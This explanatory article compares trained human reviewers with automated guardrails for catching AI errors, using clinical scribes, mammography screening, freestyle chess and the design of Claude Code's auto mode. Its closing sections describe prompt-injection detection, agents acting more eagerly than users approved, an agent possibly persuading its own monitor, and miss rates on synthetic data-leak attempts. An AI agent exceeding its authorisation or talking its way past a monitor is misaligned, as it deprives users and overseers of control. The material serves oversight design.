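# Trained users working with AI, or automated guardrails: which is more reliable?

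## What is being compared, and how reliability is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes give wrong answers or take harmful actions. Trained users and automated guardrails are the two main ways to stop these errors before they do damage. A trained user knows how the system tends to fail and corrects or rejects what it produces. A guardrail is an automated check outside the main model that blocks, changes or holds back an output or action without human involvement. Anyone who deploys AI has to decide how far to trust each. Comparing them requires measuring at least how often each lets errors through and how often each damages correct work.

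### Four ways to handle an AI draft

An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Two of the scribes wrote up physical examinations for consultations held by telephone.

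A clinic could use such a scribe in four ways. It could use the AI alone, so that the draft goes straight into the record. It could add a guardrail, which is a second program, often another language model, that compares the draft with the transcript and holds back or rewrites a note that fails. It could rely on a trained user, in this case a doctor who reads the draft, edits it and signs. Or it could use both, so that the program checks every note and the doctor reads either all of them or only the ones the program flags. Escalation means sending a doubtful or disputed note to a person, or to another reviewer, for a decision.

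A doctor and an AI scribe working on the same note form a human-AI team, as long as the doctor can change or reject the draft. Some writers call such a team a centaur, a term from chess.

In this comparison, a trained user is someone who has learned how an AI system works, where it fails or how to check it, which is different from being trained in the subject. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) separates domain experts, who can judge an output from their knowledge of the field, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. A cardiologist with twenty years' experience who has never heard that AI scribes can record examinations that never took place is only a domain expert. A colleague who has heard this will check the examination section first. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives a reason to expect a difference. An overseer has to notice the relevant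 cue before judging it, and gaps in training can make the cue harder to notice.

### Catches, misses and false alarms

The catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous items that a checker stops or corrects, and the miss rate is the share it lets through. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct or safe items that it wrongly blocks or overturns. Neither the catch rate nor the false-alarm rate means much without the other, since a checker that rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. Raw counts of flags are even less informative. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), physicians flagged errors in 57 of 100 cases and two versions of a guardrail flagged them in 43 and 36, but those totals alone don't show how many of the physicians' extra flags were false alarms.

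When a person does the checking, accepting a wrong AI answer is called overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is called under-reliance. Much of the literature calls the tendency to overrely automation bias. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 16 measured the accuracy of the final decision, which does not show whether people distinguished good advice from bad. Someone who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 90% of the time will score 90% without checking anything.

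A person's rates can also change over time. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention of someone who must approve many requests, most of them harmless. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from the AI developer Anthropic, uses the term for programmers who click "approve" on one command after another from the company's coding tool. Skill erosion happens more slowly, as a person who works with AI loses the ability to do or check the task without it. Either could make a catch rate measured in someone's first hour a poor estimate of their rate in the hundredth.

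The AI's measured error rate depends on the standard and the unit used. Fox and colleagues had AI reviewers judge a fifth of the notes again under a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, and the share of suspected errors that the reviewers upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a failure. The unit matters because a single bad line makes the whole note count as a failure, so the error rate per note will be higher than the rate per statement. Error rates for a person and a guardrail are therefore not comparable if they were measured under different standards or in different units.

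### Better than the person, or better than the AI?

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, had six emergency physicians in Seoul write discharge notes for 50 cases by hand, then edit AI drafts for the same cases. Three other physicians scored the notes blind, from 1 to 5. Mean correctness was 4.20 for the handwritten notes, 4.38 for the edited drafts and 4.45 for the drafts that nobody had touched. So the AI improved the doctors' notes, and on this measure the doctors did not improve the AI's. (The gap between edited and unedited drafts is fragile. The raters saw each draft six times, and when the researchers counted only the first viewing, the edited notes differed from the drafts only in being more concise.)

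Researchers say a team of a person and an AI shows augmentation when it does better than the person alone, and synergy when it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) write synergy as two inequalities, one comparing the team with the person and the other comparing it with the AI. A team can satisfy either without the other. A study that never tests the AI alone can therefore show augmentation but not synergy, as *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, points out. Most studies don't test the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) collected 1,955 effects for *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI, and only 171 came with a result for the AI alone.

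The right test depends on the decision. A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors a drafting tool needs to know whether they do better with it than without it, which is what augmentation measures. A hospital deciding whether a doctor's review makes an AI safer needs to compare the reviewed output with what would reach the patient without review. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, a doctor 80%, and the two together 90%. The AI has raised the doctor's accuracy by ten percentage points, but the doctor's review has doubled the AI's error rate, from 5% to 10%. If the hospital already runs a guardrail, the baseline for judging the review is the AI with that guardrail.

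A person and an AI can outperform both working alone only if they err on different cases, which is called complementarity. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) instead uses the word for the achieved result, called synergy above. The distinction is useful because a team may not use the room for improvement that complementarity provides. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found such room on 12.7% of test items, where unassisted people were right and an AI was wrong.

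### The break-even rule

Whether a checker raises or lowers accuracy comes down to simple bookkeeping. Let e be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, c the checker's catch rate and f its false-alarm rate. Assume for now that every catch turns a wrong answer into a right one, and every false alarm turns a right answer into a wrong one. The checker then repairs c × e of all answers and spoils f × (1 − e) of them, so that

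accuracy after checking = (1 − e) + c × e − f × (1 − e).

The checker improves accuracy only if c × e exceeds f × (1 − e).

In an invented example, an AI gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 of the wrong answers (c = 40%) and spoils 45 of the 900 right ones (f = 5%). This leaves 895 right answers, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%, even though the reviewer looks competent on both measures. The reviewer would break even at an f of about 4.4%.

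If the same reviewer works with a better AI, one that gets only 10 answers in 1,000 wrong, the reviewer corrects 4 of them. Review then improves accuracy only if the reviewer spoils at most 3 of the 990 right answers, so f must stay below about 0.4%. At the earlier 5% rate, the reviewer would spoil about 50 right answers and lower accuracy from 99% to roughly 94.5%.

| AI error rate (e) | Right answers per wrong one | Break-even f when c = 40% | Break-even f when c = 100% |
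|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| 10% | 9 | 4.4% | 11.1% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% | 1.0% |

The last column shows that when an AI errs once in a hundred answers, even a checker that catches every error does net harm if it also overturns more than about 1% of the good answers.

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same identity for language models that revise their answers. The invented figures are also realistic. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a model with 89.3% accuracy on yes/no reading questions corrected 122 errors when told to reconsider, but overturned 159 right answers. Its catch rate was 35% and its false-alarm rate was 5.4%, so its accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

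People can also make the combined result less accurate than the AI alone. In one of the datasets that Campagner and colleagues analysed, twelve radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans, saw a simulated AI's answer, and then made a final decision. The AI was right in 1,242 of 1,548 recorded decisions. The radiologists avoided 203 of its 306 errors, about two-thirds, but were wrong in 249 decisions where the AI was right. Accuracy was 76% for the radiologists alone, 77% for the team and 80% for the AI. Campagner and colleagues also prove that if the AI is more accurate than the human, and the final decision matches their shared answer whenever they agree, the team beats the AI exactly when human overrides are right more often than they are wrong.

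The rule describes what happened in a given set of cases, and it predicts poorly if someone uses values of c and f from other cases. Reitich insists that these rates are specific to a particular task, set-up and standard of success. A reviewer working with a much better AI may well overturn fewer of its answers, and may also stop checking them.

A reviewer can also detect an error without the error getting fixed. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a language model reviewing its own work detected more errors than any other reviewer in the experiment but did not significantly improve accuracy. It also rejected 35% of the correct answers. These false rejections did little damage, largely because the model receiving the reviews ignored 83% of them. For the rule to hold, c has to count repairs, and f has to count answers that actually got worse.

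### When a missed error costs more than a false alarm

Accuracy treats all mistakes as equal, which is seldom how a hospital sees them. Let a missed error cost k times as much as a false alarm. The checker is then worth having if

k × c × e > f × (1 − e).

In the invented example, the reviewer corrects 40 answers and spoils 45, so the review does more good than harm if k is above 45/40, or about 1.13. With the better AI, and f still at 5%, k has to exceed about 12. If the misses are unrecorded penicillin allergies and the false alarms are deletions of a harmless remark about a cough, k is far higher than 12, and the review is worthwhile even if it lowers accuracy.

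In the Seoul experiment, the physicians' editing did not improve average correctness. But one of the 50 AI drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied, and five of the six physicians removed the entry; the least experienced left it in. An average score hides this kind of error, though a single fabrication is weak evidence for any rate.

The weight k needs a basis, because a generous enough guess can justify any checker. False alarms can also do harm. A reviewer who strikes out a real allergy, for example, creates the very error the review was meant to prevent. Checking itself uses resources, so Zhang includes a separate term for the computation a second pass requires. For a human reviewer, the equivalent would be wages and delay.

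The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the checker does with the flagged answer. The break-even rule applies when the checker overturns it. A guardrail that only holds answers back leaves the right ones intact. With the same rates as the invented reviewer, it would stop 85 answers, 40 of them wrong, and release 915, 60 of them wrong. Accuracy among the released answers would rise from 90% to 93.4%. Any such guardrail improves the accuracy of what it releases if it stops a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. However, 85 patients would be without a note until somebody dealt with the held answers.

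A detector with a higher catch rate can therefore be the worse choice. In a companion study of scribes, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built two automated detectors for facts missing from a note. The first caught 24.6% of the flawed notes with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, and the second caught 36.9% with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. If one note in ten had such a gap, then per 1,000 notes the first would raise about 25 true alarms and 24 false ones, and the second 37 true and 56 false. Whether 12 more catches justify 32 more false alarms depends on k.

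### The three positions

Some would rely on trained people, because a person who understands both the case and how the AI tends to behave can catch errors that no designer of an automated check foresaw. Others would rely on guardrails, because an automated check works the same way on the thousandth item as on the first, whereas people often approve things without checking them carefully. A third group would run automated checks on everything and have people review the cases that are doubtful or high-stakes.

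Dividing the work between people and automated checks makes sense only if something reliably identifies the doubtful cases. Disagreement between checkers may do so. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an expert reviewed claims that an automated verifier had accepted. The expert found that 27.3% were wrong among those a second AI judge had disputed, compared with 2.2% in a random sample. The two approaches also overlap in practice. In August 2026, Anthropic announced *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, replacing most human approvals in its coding tool with an automated check. It still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

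## The case for trained people working with AI

In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a partnership that divided work between people and computers according to what each does well. People would set goals, form hypotheses and evaluate results while computers did the routine work, as Tong recounts in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026). Today's case for trained users adds the claim that someone who knows both the work and how the AI tends to behave will stop errors that an automated check would let through. The argument has five premises. Experiments can test the first four, and the fifth is partly a matter of law and ethics.

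### What the argument assumes

**People know things about a case that the AI never receives.** An AI scribe works from the audio of a consultation. The doctor also saw the patient limp in, and may remember that this patient always plays down symptoms. If the patient misstates a dose, a guardrail that compares the note with the transcript will find that they match, but a doctor who prescribed the drug may spot the mistake. This advantage depends on how much relevant information the system lacks, so it shrinks when a clinic connects the scribe to its patient records.

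**People can notice failures that nobody specified in advance.** *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes this argument about AI agents, which carry out many steps without step-by-step instructions. Developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take or every way it could go wrong. Tests before release therefore can't cover every failure, and someone has to judge the actions as they happen. But Mitchell and colleagues also stress that an agent can produce plans and actions faster than anyone can review them, so a person who would recognise a strange action may never see it. A guardrail built on a language model might also recognise a failure for which nobody wrote a rule. Finding out which catches more would require testing both on the same failures.

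**People and AI make different errors.** Shi and colleagues found this, but in people who hadn't seen the AI's answer. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional association for researchers who study how people work with technology, doubts that people's judgement stays independent once they have seen it. In its policy statement *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, HFES argues that people anchor on an AI's recommendation and then gather evidence for or against it, which invites confirmation bias. People can then repeat AI errors that they wouldn't have made alone.

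**People can correct an output instead of blocking it.** A doctor can delete an invented splint from a note and keep the rest, as most of the physicians in Seoul did. Some guardrails also rewrite outputs, so this argument favors people only if they make better corrections.

**People can be responsible for the result.** A hospital can discipline a doctor who signs a false note, and the patient can demand an explanation. Neither remedy works on a filter. Whether this accountability makes people check more carefully is an empirical question, separate from the moral and legal question of whether someone ought to answer for a decision. HFES considers it wrong to hold users accountable for a system's performance, because they often don't know when it has stopped performing properly, and the society wants developers to bear the liability. The objection is a good one when the person who signs could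 not have found the error, because holding them accountable then changes who is blamed without lowering the miss rate.

### The amateurs who won at freestyle chess

The best-known story in favour of trained users comes from chess. Garry Kasparov was world champion when he lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) describes how he then tried playing with a computer instead of against one. In León in 1998, he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov played a match in which each had a PC running an engine, a program that analyses positions and proposes moves. They drew 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. Kasparov concluded that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

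In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Several groups of strong grandmasters entered, each with several computers. At first, as Kasparov expected, teams of people and machines beat the strongest computers playing alone, and the chess supercomputer Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Four days before the final ended, ChessBase, the chess-software company that ran the site, tentatively concluded in *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer.

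Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the Freestyle Chess Tournament using three ordinary computers. Their US ratings were 1685 and 1398, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), and the field included grandmasters rated about 1,000 points higher. In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had his own computers and a strong colleague, by 2.5 to 1.5.

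The pair explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, based on their own experience or on what the engines agreed on. Each then analysed different lines of play. When one found a strong continuation, they examined it together and compared evaluations from different engines, mainly Shredder and Fritz. They knew how each engine evaluated particular kinds of position, and they allowed for the horizon effect, in which a program misjudges a position because the decisive event lies just beyond its search depth. At move 23 of the decisive game, which they won, almost every engine ranked a quiet pawn move highest. Cramton and Stephen moved their queen instead, because this forced Dobrov to misplace his own queen before he could advance his central pawns.

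Cramton and Stephen were weaker at chess than their opponents but knew the AI better, which is close to what a trained user is meant to be. They had also prepared hard. Stephen had tried out the opening of that game in hundreds of engine matches. Kasparov concluded that ordinary players with machines and a better process could beat a strong computer playing alone and, more remarkably to him, strong players with machines and a worse process.

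A single tournament is weak evidence for such a general rule. Nobody gave the amateurs' process to the grandmasters or made the amateurs play without it, so the claim that process explains the result is Kasparov's interpretation. The final was also close. Still, the event shows that two people far below master level could overrule the engines of 2005 and benefit from doing so.

### When the engines improved

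By 2007, machines playing alone were catching up. That June, Mission Control, a 32-processor machine, came first in the main event of the sixth tournament in the series, which had 112 participants (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). About a week later, Vasik Rajlich won the final with his wife Iweta, an international master, while Mission Control came sixth (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007).

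*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares the quality of moves rather than tournament placings, which depend on luck and opponents' mistakes. It uses Stockfish 4, a 2013 engine, to analyse games from all eight tournaments in the freestyle series, which ran from 2005 to 2008, and games that engines played alone in the same years. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, but their average error per move was slightly larger than the engines'. When the comparison included five more years of engines, the teams still led in matching moves and were nearly level on errors. The two measures can differ because a team may find the best move more often but make larger errors when it misses. The comparison slightly disadvantaged the teams because the engine-only matches with the smallest errors allowed more thinking time.

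Later results favour the machines. In 2017 the engine Zor won a freestyle event on the Infinity Chess server, and the best human-AI team came third. In a later book, quoted in Collins's *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, Kasparov accepted that machines will be better than people at chess for the rest of human history. The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that an engine that started each game without one of its knights beat Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, 14–2 in a series of fast games.

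This gap makes it much harder for a person to be right more often than wrong when overriding the engine. In 2005 two well-prepared amateurs could recognise positions that Fritz misjudged. A player who loses to today's engine even when starting a knight ahead has little chance of telling, from the board alone, when the engine has made a mistake.

A weaker form of Kasparov's point about process still holds. Even if nobody can improve on any single engine move, it may still matter which engines a team runs, how long they analyse each position and which openings the team has studied. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* describes opening research as joint work between player and engine, though ChessBase has an interest here because the page promotes a database of correspondence games. But a program could also compare two engines and spend more time where they disagree, so a better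 process may keep beating a worse one long after people are no longer needed to run it.

Chess also leaves out the strongest premise, that the person may know something the machine doesn't. As Kasparov notes, both players can see all the information all the time, so nobody at the board knows a relevant fact that the engine lacks. The decline of the chess centaur is therefore good evidence about people judging the same data as a stronger machine, but much weaker evidence about a doctor who knows something that isn't in the recording.

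### The MASAI breast-screening trial

A much larger test of a human-AI team took place in Swedish breast screening. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, which is expensive and, in many countries, hard to staff. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support.

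*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a procedure in which a commercial system, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Earlier studies of the same software had found 87–90% of screen-detected cancers in that top tenth. The radiologists saw the risk score from the start. The software could also mark suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or above, but the radiologists first read the images without the marks. They were told to recall every woman in the riskiest 1% for further tests, except for obvious false positives.

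The AI therefore never cleared or recalled a woman on its own. Its score determined how much human attention each examination received. The radiologists were highly experienced. Only those with more than two years in breast imaging could read alone, and 14 of the 16 had more than five. Difficult cases could go to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports how many cancers screening detected in each group. The main outcome took longer because it concerned interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports those results, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer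 screening* gives the counts.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

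The AI-supported group had 29% more cancers detected with 44% fewer readings, and nearly the same false-positive rate. Sensitivity, the share of cancers caught, was 338 of 420 in the AI-supported group and 262 of 355 in the comparison group. A specificity of 98.5% means that 1.5% of people without cancer received a false alarm.

The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. This meets the trial's goal of showing that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%. It does not establish that AI lowered the rate, so Lund University's headline about fewer missed cancers overstates the result.

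AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer turned up afterwards. The next screening round might have found many of the others, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier. Some might never have caused harm, and Lång and colleagues named such overdiagnosis as a possible side effect to assess. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and Hernström and colleagues describe the additional invasive cancers as mainly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. Early detection of real disease is therefore a plausible explanation for much of the gain.

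MASAI compared radiologists working with AI against two radiologists working without it, but did not test AI alone. It is therefore strong evidence of augmentation but not direct evidence of synergy. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reviews another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, close enough to count as no worse. The ratio for radiologists with AI in MASAI was 1.29, which hints that they might detect more cancers than AI alone, but the two studies differed in software and design.

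False alarms are another reason to keep the radiologists. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled nine studies and found that AI alone had a sensitivity of 73.3% and a specificity of 92.4%. At that specificity, a programme would wrongly recall about 75 women in every 1,000, compared with about 15 in MASAI. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more cancers. Ciurescu and colleagues rate the certainty of these accuracy figures as very low. They support using AI as a second reader and to sort cases, but not to replace the radiologist.

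The trial tested the scores, the marks and the second reader for high-risk cases together at one reading unit, so it does not show how much each contributed to the gain. It also does not isolate the effect of teaching people how an AI fails. The protocol required experience in breast imaging, which is expertise in the field rather than in AI. Trials with physicians who received training in AI address the effect of that training more directly.

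### Designing oversight around people

HFES supports relying on trained users, but only under conditions that few products would meet. (By "guardrails" it means protections for the people who use AI, not automated checks.) It wants developers to train users in a system's capabilities, limits and behaviour, show that the training works on newcomers, and provide new training whenever they update the software. For safety-critical uses, it also wants tests with representative users in realistic conditions. The tests would have to show that operators can detect a failing AI and take over in time, even when inattentive or busy with something else.

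Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic about current practice. They consider human oversight of agents necessary but argue that the way companies now build and deploy agents undermines it. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", which holds that the more a system does by itself, the less practice and awareness its operator has when they need to step in. In their view, supervising AI weakens the skills needed to supervise it. They also describe a feedback loop that arises if a developer treats users' approvals as a sign of success and trains on them. Tired users' approvals then reinforce smooth, confident plans that are easy to approve without scrutiny.

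Some of their remedies depend on developers. An interface could prompt users to record their own judgement before it displays the AI's, much like the MASAI rule that radiologists read the images before seeing the marks. It could also group related actions for review, require explicit verification before a consequential step, and leave whatever needs no judgement to automated checks. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff, have them practise without AI, and assign reviews to people whose jobs are separate from those of anyone who benefits from an approval.

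Employers could also estimate a reviewer's catch rate directly by planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer finds. To estimate the false-alarm rate, they would need to include items known to be correct. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that staff may start adjusting their work to score well on the measure.

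*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan is under way. This explains why adapting would be harder, but it doesn't show that the proposed remedies would work. It is a position paper and reports no experiment in which the full set of measures restored good oversight. An advocate of guardrails could also accept its whole diagnosis and conclude that companies should rely on people less.

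The European Union has made trained human oversight of high-risk AI systems a legal requirement. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret outputs, and override or disregard them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 4, on AI literacy, covers far more than high-risk systems. As adopted in 2024, it requires companies that provide or use AI to take measures to ensure, as best they can, that their staff know enough about it.

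The literacy duty began to apply in February 2025, and most high-risk duties were originally due to follow in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties and replacing companies' literacy duty with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy. Neither timetable resolves the problem Mitchell and colleagues see in such rules, which specify what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether a person can realistically do it at every decision.

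## How automated guardrails work, and the case for them

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can keep pace with AI agents, but automated checks can. Guardrails range from a list of forbidden commands to a language model that reviews another model's work, and different kinds fail in different ways.

### Fixed rules and sandboxes

The simplest guardrail is a list of text patterns written by the user or developer. A coding agent such as Claude Code works by issuing commands to a computer. Before a command runs, a program can check it against the list, then allow it, block it or ask the user. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, block commands that delete a folder and everything inside it, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic.

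A sandbox limits what a command can reach. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes Claude Code's version, which isolates commands from the network and the wider file system. The tool can write only to the folder where it started and its subfolders, so an attempt to overwrite a file elsewhere fails, whatever the agent was trying to do. Anthropic considers sandboxing safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

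Fixed rules behave predictably, but they can't express much of what people want to forbid. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security instructions that programmers write for Claude Code in plain English with the tool's built-in controls. In an automated count, 16.6% of the instructions had a matching control, and human annotators' labels suggest the true share is lower. For example, no permission pattern can enforce "never commit secrets", because the patterns don't inspect a file's contents.

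### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A classifier sorts text into categories, such as acceptable and unacceptable. An input classifier checks what goes into the main model, such as a user's request or a web page, and an output classifier checks what the model produces. Depending on the result, the system passes the text on, blocks it, adds a warning or sends it to a person.

Some classifiers apply a policy that the operator writes, and others apply a fixed list of harms. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds on a coding agent's commands. Qwen3Guard, which uses a fixed list, blocked no commands in a set of 204 tasks, half of which were dangerous. Its list probably has no category for a build script that deletes the wrong files.

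### Declining to answer

A system can also avoid an error by not answering. An external check can enforce this by estimating how likely an answer is to be right and withholding it if the estimate falls below a cutoff. One way to estimate this is to ask the model the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Models also abstain on their own, some far more often than others.

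*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, tests models on factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and unanswered questions. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. It was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

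This doesn't mean that Astra gets 59% of all questions wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the benchmark's own results page, at 68%. Its net score, which in effect subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 46. This implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly two-thirds of those it didn't answer correctly. A hypothetical model that answered only 40% of the questions correctly, but gave wrong answers to just 4% of the rest, would be wrong on about 2% of all questions. A clinic might well prefer that model, despite its lower accuracy, if a wrong answer does much more harm than a missing one.

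### Checking answers against a source

A guardrail can check an answer against a document it should agree with. It splits the answer into claims, finds the most relevant passage for each, and has a language model judge whether the passage supports the claim. It can then delete, rewrite or flag unsupported claims. Artificial Analysis uses this kind of check in its version of a legal benchmark, where work gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

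An error in the source, like the misstated dose in a consultation, still passes. Omissions are also hard to catch because there is no claim to compare, which may be why Fox and colleagues' detectors missed most of them.

Error detectors for computer code are easier to score, because a test suite can mix programs that contain known flaws with safe ones. *ABSENTIA* (2026) describes an AI system that inspects web applications for security flaws. The researchers tested it on a suite of Python programs, once with each of two language models. With MiniMax-2.5, the system caught between 45% and 100% of the flaws, depending on the category, and wrongly flagged 42% of the safe cases overall. With Claude Sonnet 5, it caught every flaw in eight of the nine categories and half the flaws in the ninth. False alarms fell in every category that had any, though in one category the system still flagged 46%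 of the safe cases. A detector of invented facts could do better or worse than this detector of security flaws.

### Moving the threshold

Many classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the score at which the guardrail blocks an action. Suppose a classifier rates 1,000 actions for danger from 0 to 100, and 10 of them are dangerous. If the guardrail blocks everything above 30, it might stop 9 of the dangerous actions and 80 safe ones. If it blocks only above 80, it might stop 6 dangerous actions and 4 safe ones. The lower cutoff catches 3 more dangerous actions but causes 76 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss does more than about 25 times as much harm as a false alarm.

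Changing the cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a better model, as in the *ABSENTIA* comparison, or better information.

### How auto mode reviews an action

Claude Code's auto mode combines fixed rules with classifiers, and Anthropic has described its design in detail.

One classifier scans whatever the agent reads, including web pages, files and command output. It looks for text that tries to redirect the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. If it finds any, it adds a warning before the agent sees the material.

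Fixed rules then decide which of the agent's actions need review. Tools that only read or search can run without it. The agent can also edit files inside the project without review, because version control keeps earlier copies that the user can inspect and restore. Users can add their own rules, but auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary programs. Everything else, including most commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project, goes to a second classifier.

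This second classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something. It withholds the results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions, in which an agent trying to help goes further than the user would approve. When given only the actions, the classifier missed the fewest overeager ones, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

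The review has two stages. First, a fast filter, which is instructed to err on the side of blocking, answers yes or no without reasoning. If it flags the action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and auto mode blocks the action only if this slower check also flags it.

More than twenty rules define what to block, covering irreversible deletion, sending data outside, weakening security, trusting unfamiliar code or services, bypassing review, and interfering with other people's work. A general request does not count as permission for everything related to it, so "clean up my branches" does not authorise the agent to delete a whole batch of them. In August 2026 Anthropic described a stricter category of actions that the classifier is meant never to approve, including sending code or secrets outside. A user who wants one of these actions has to leave auto mode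 or run the command personally.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If there is no one to ask, it stops.

### What its error rates measure

In March 2026 Anthropic published results for the fast filter alone and for both stages together.

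| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage works much like a higher threshold. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous. Over 10,000 actions, the fast filter alone would catch about one more dangerous action than the full system, but it would also block about 800 more safe ones. Since a false alarm usually means only a retry, using the fast filter alone might still be worthwhile when the danger is a deleted production database, but it would block too many safe actions for everyday work.

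The 17% figure is also imprecise because it is based on only 52 cases, about nine of them misses. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

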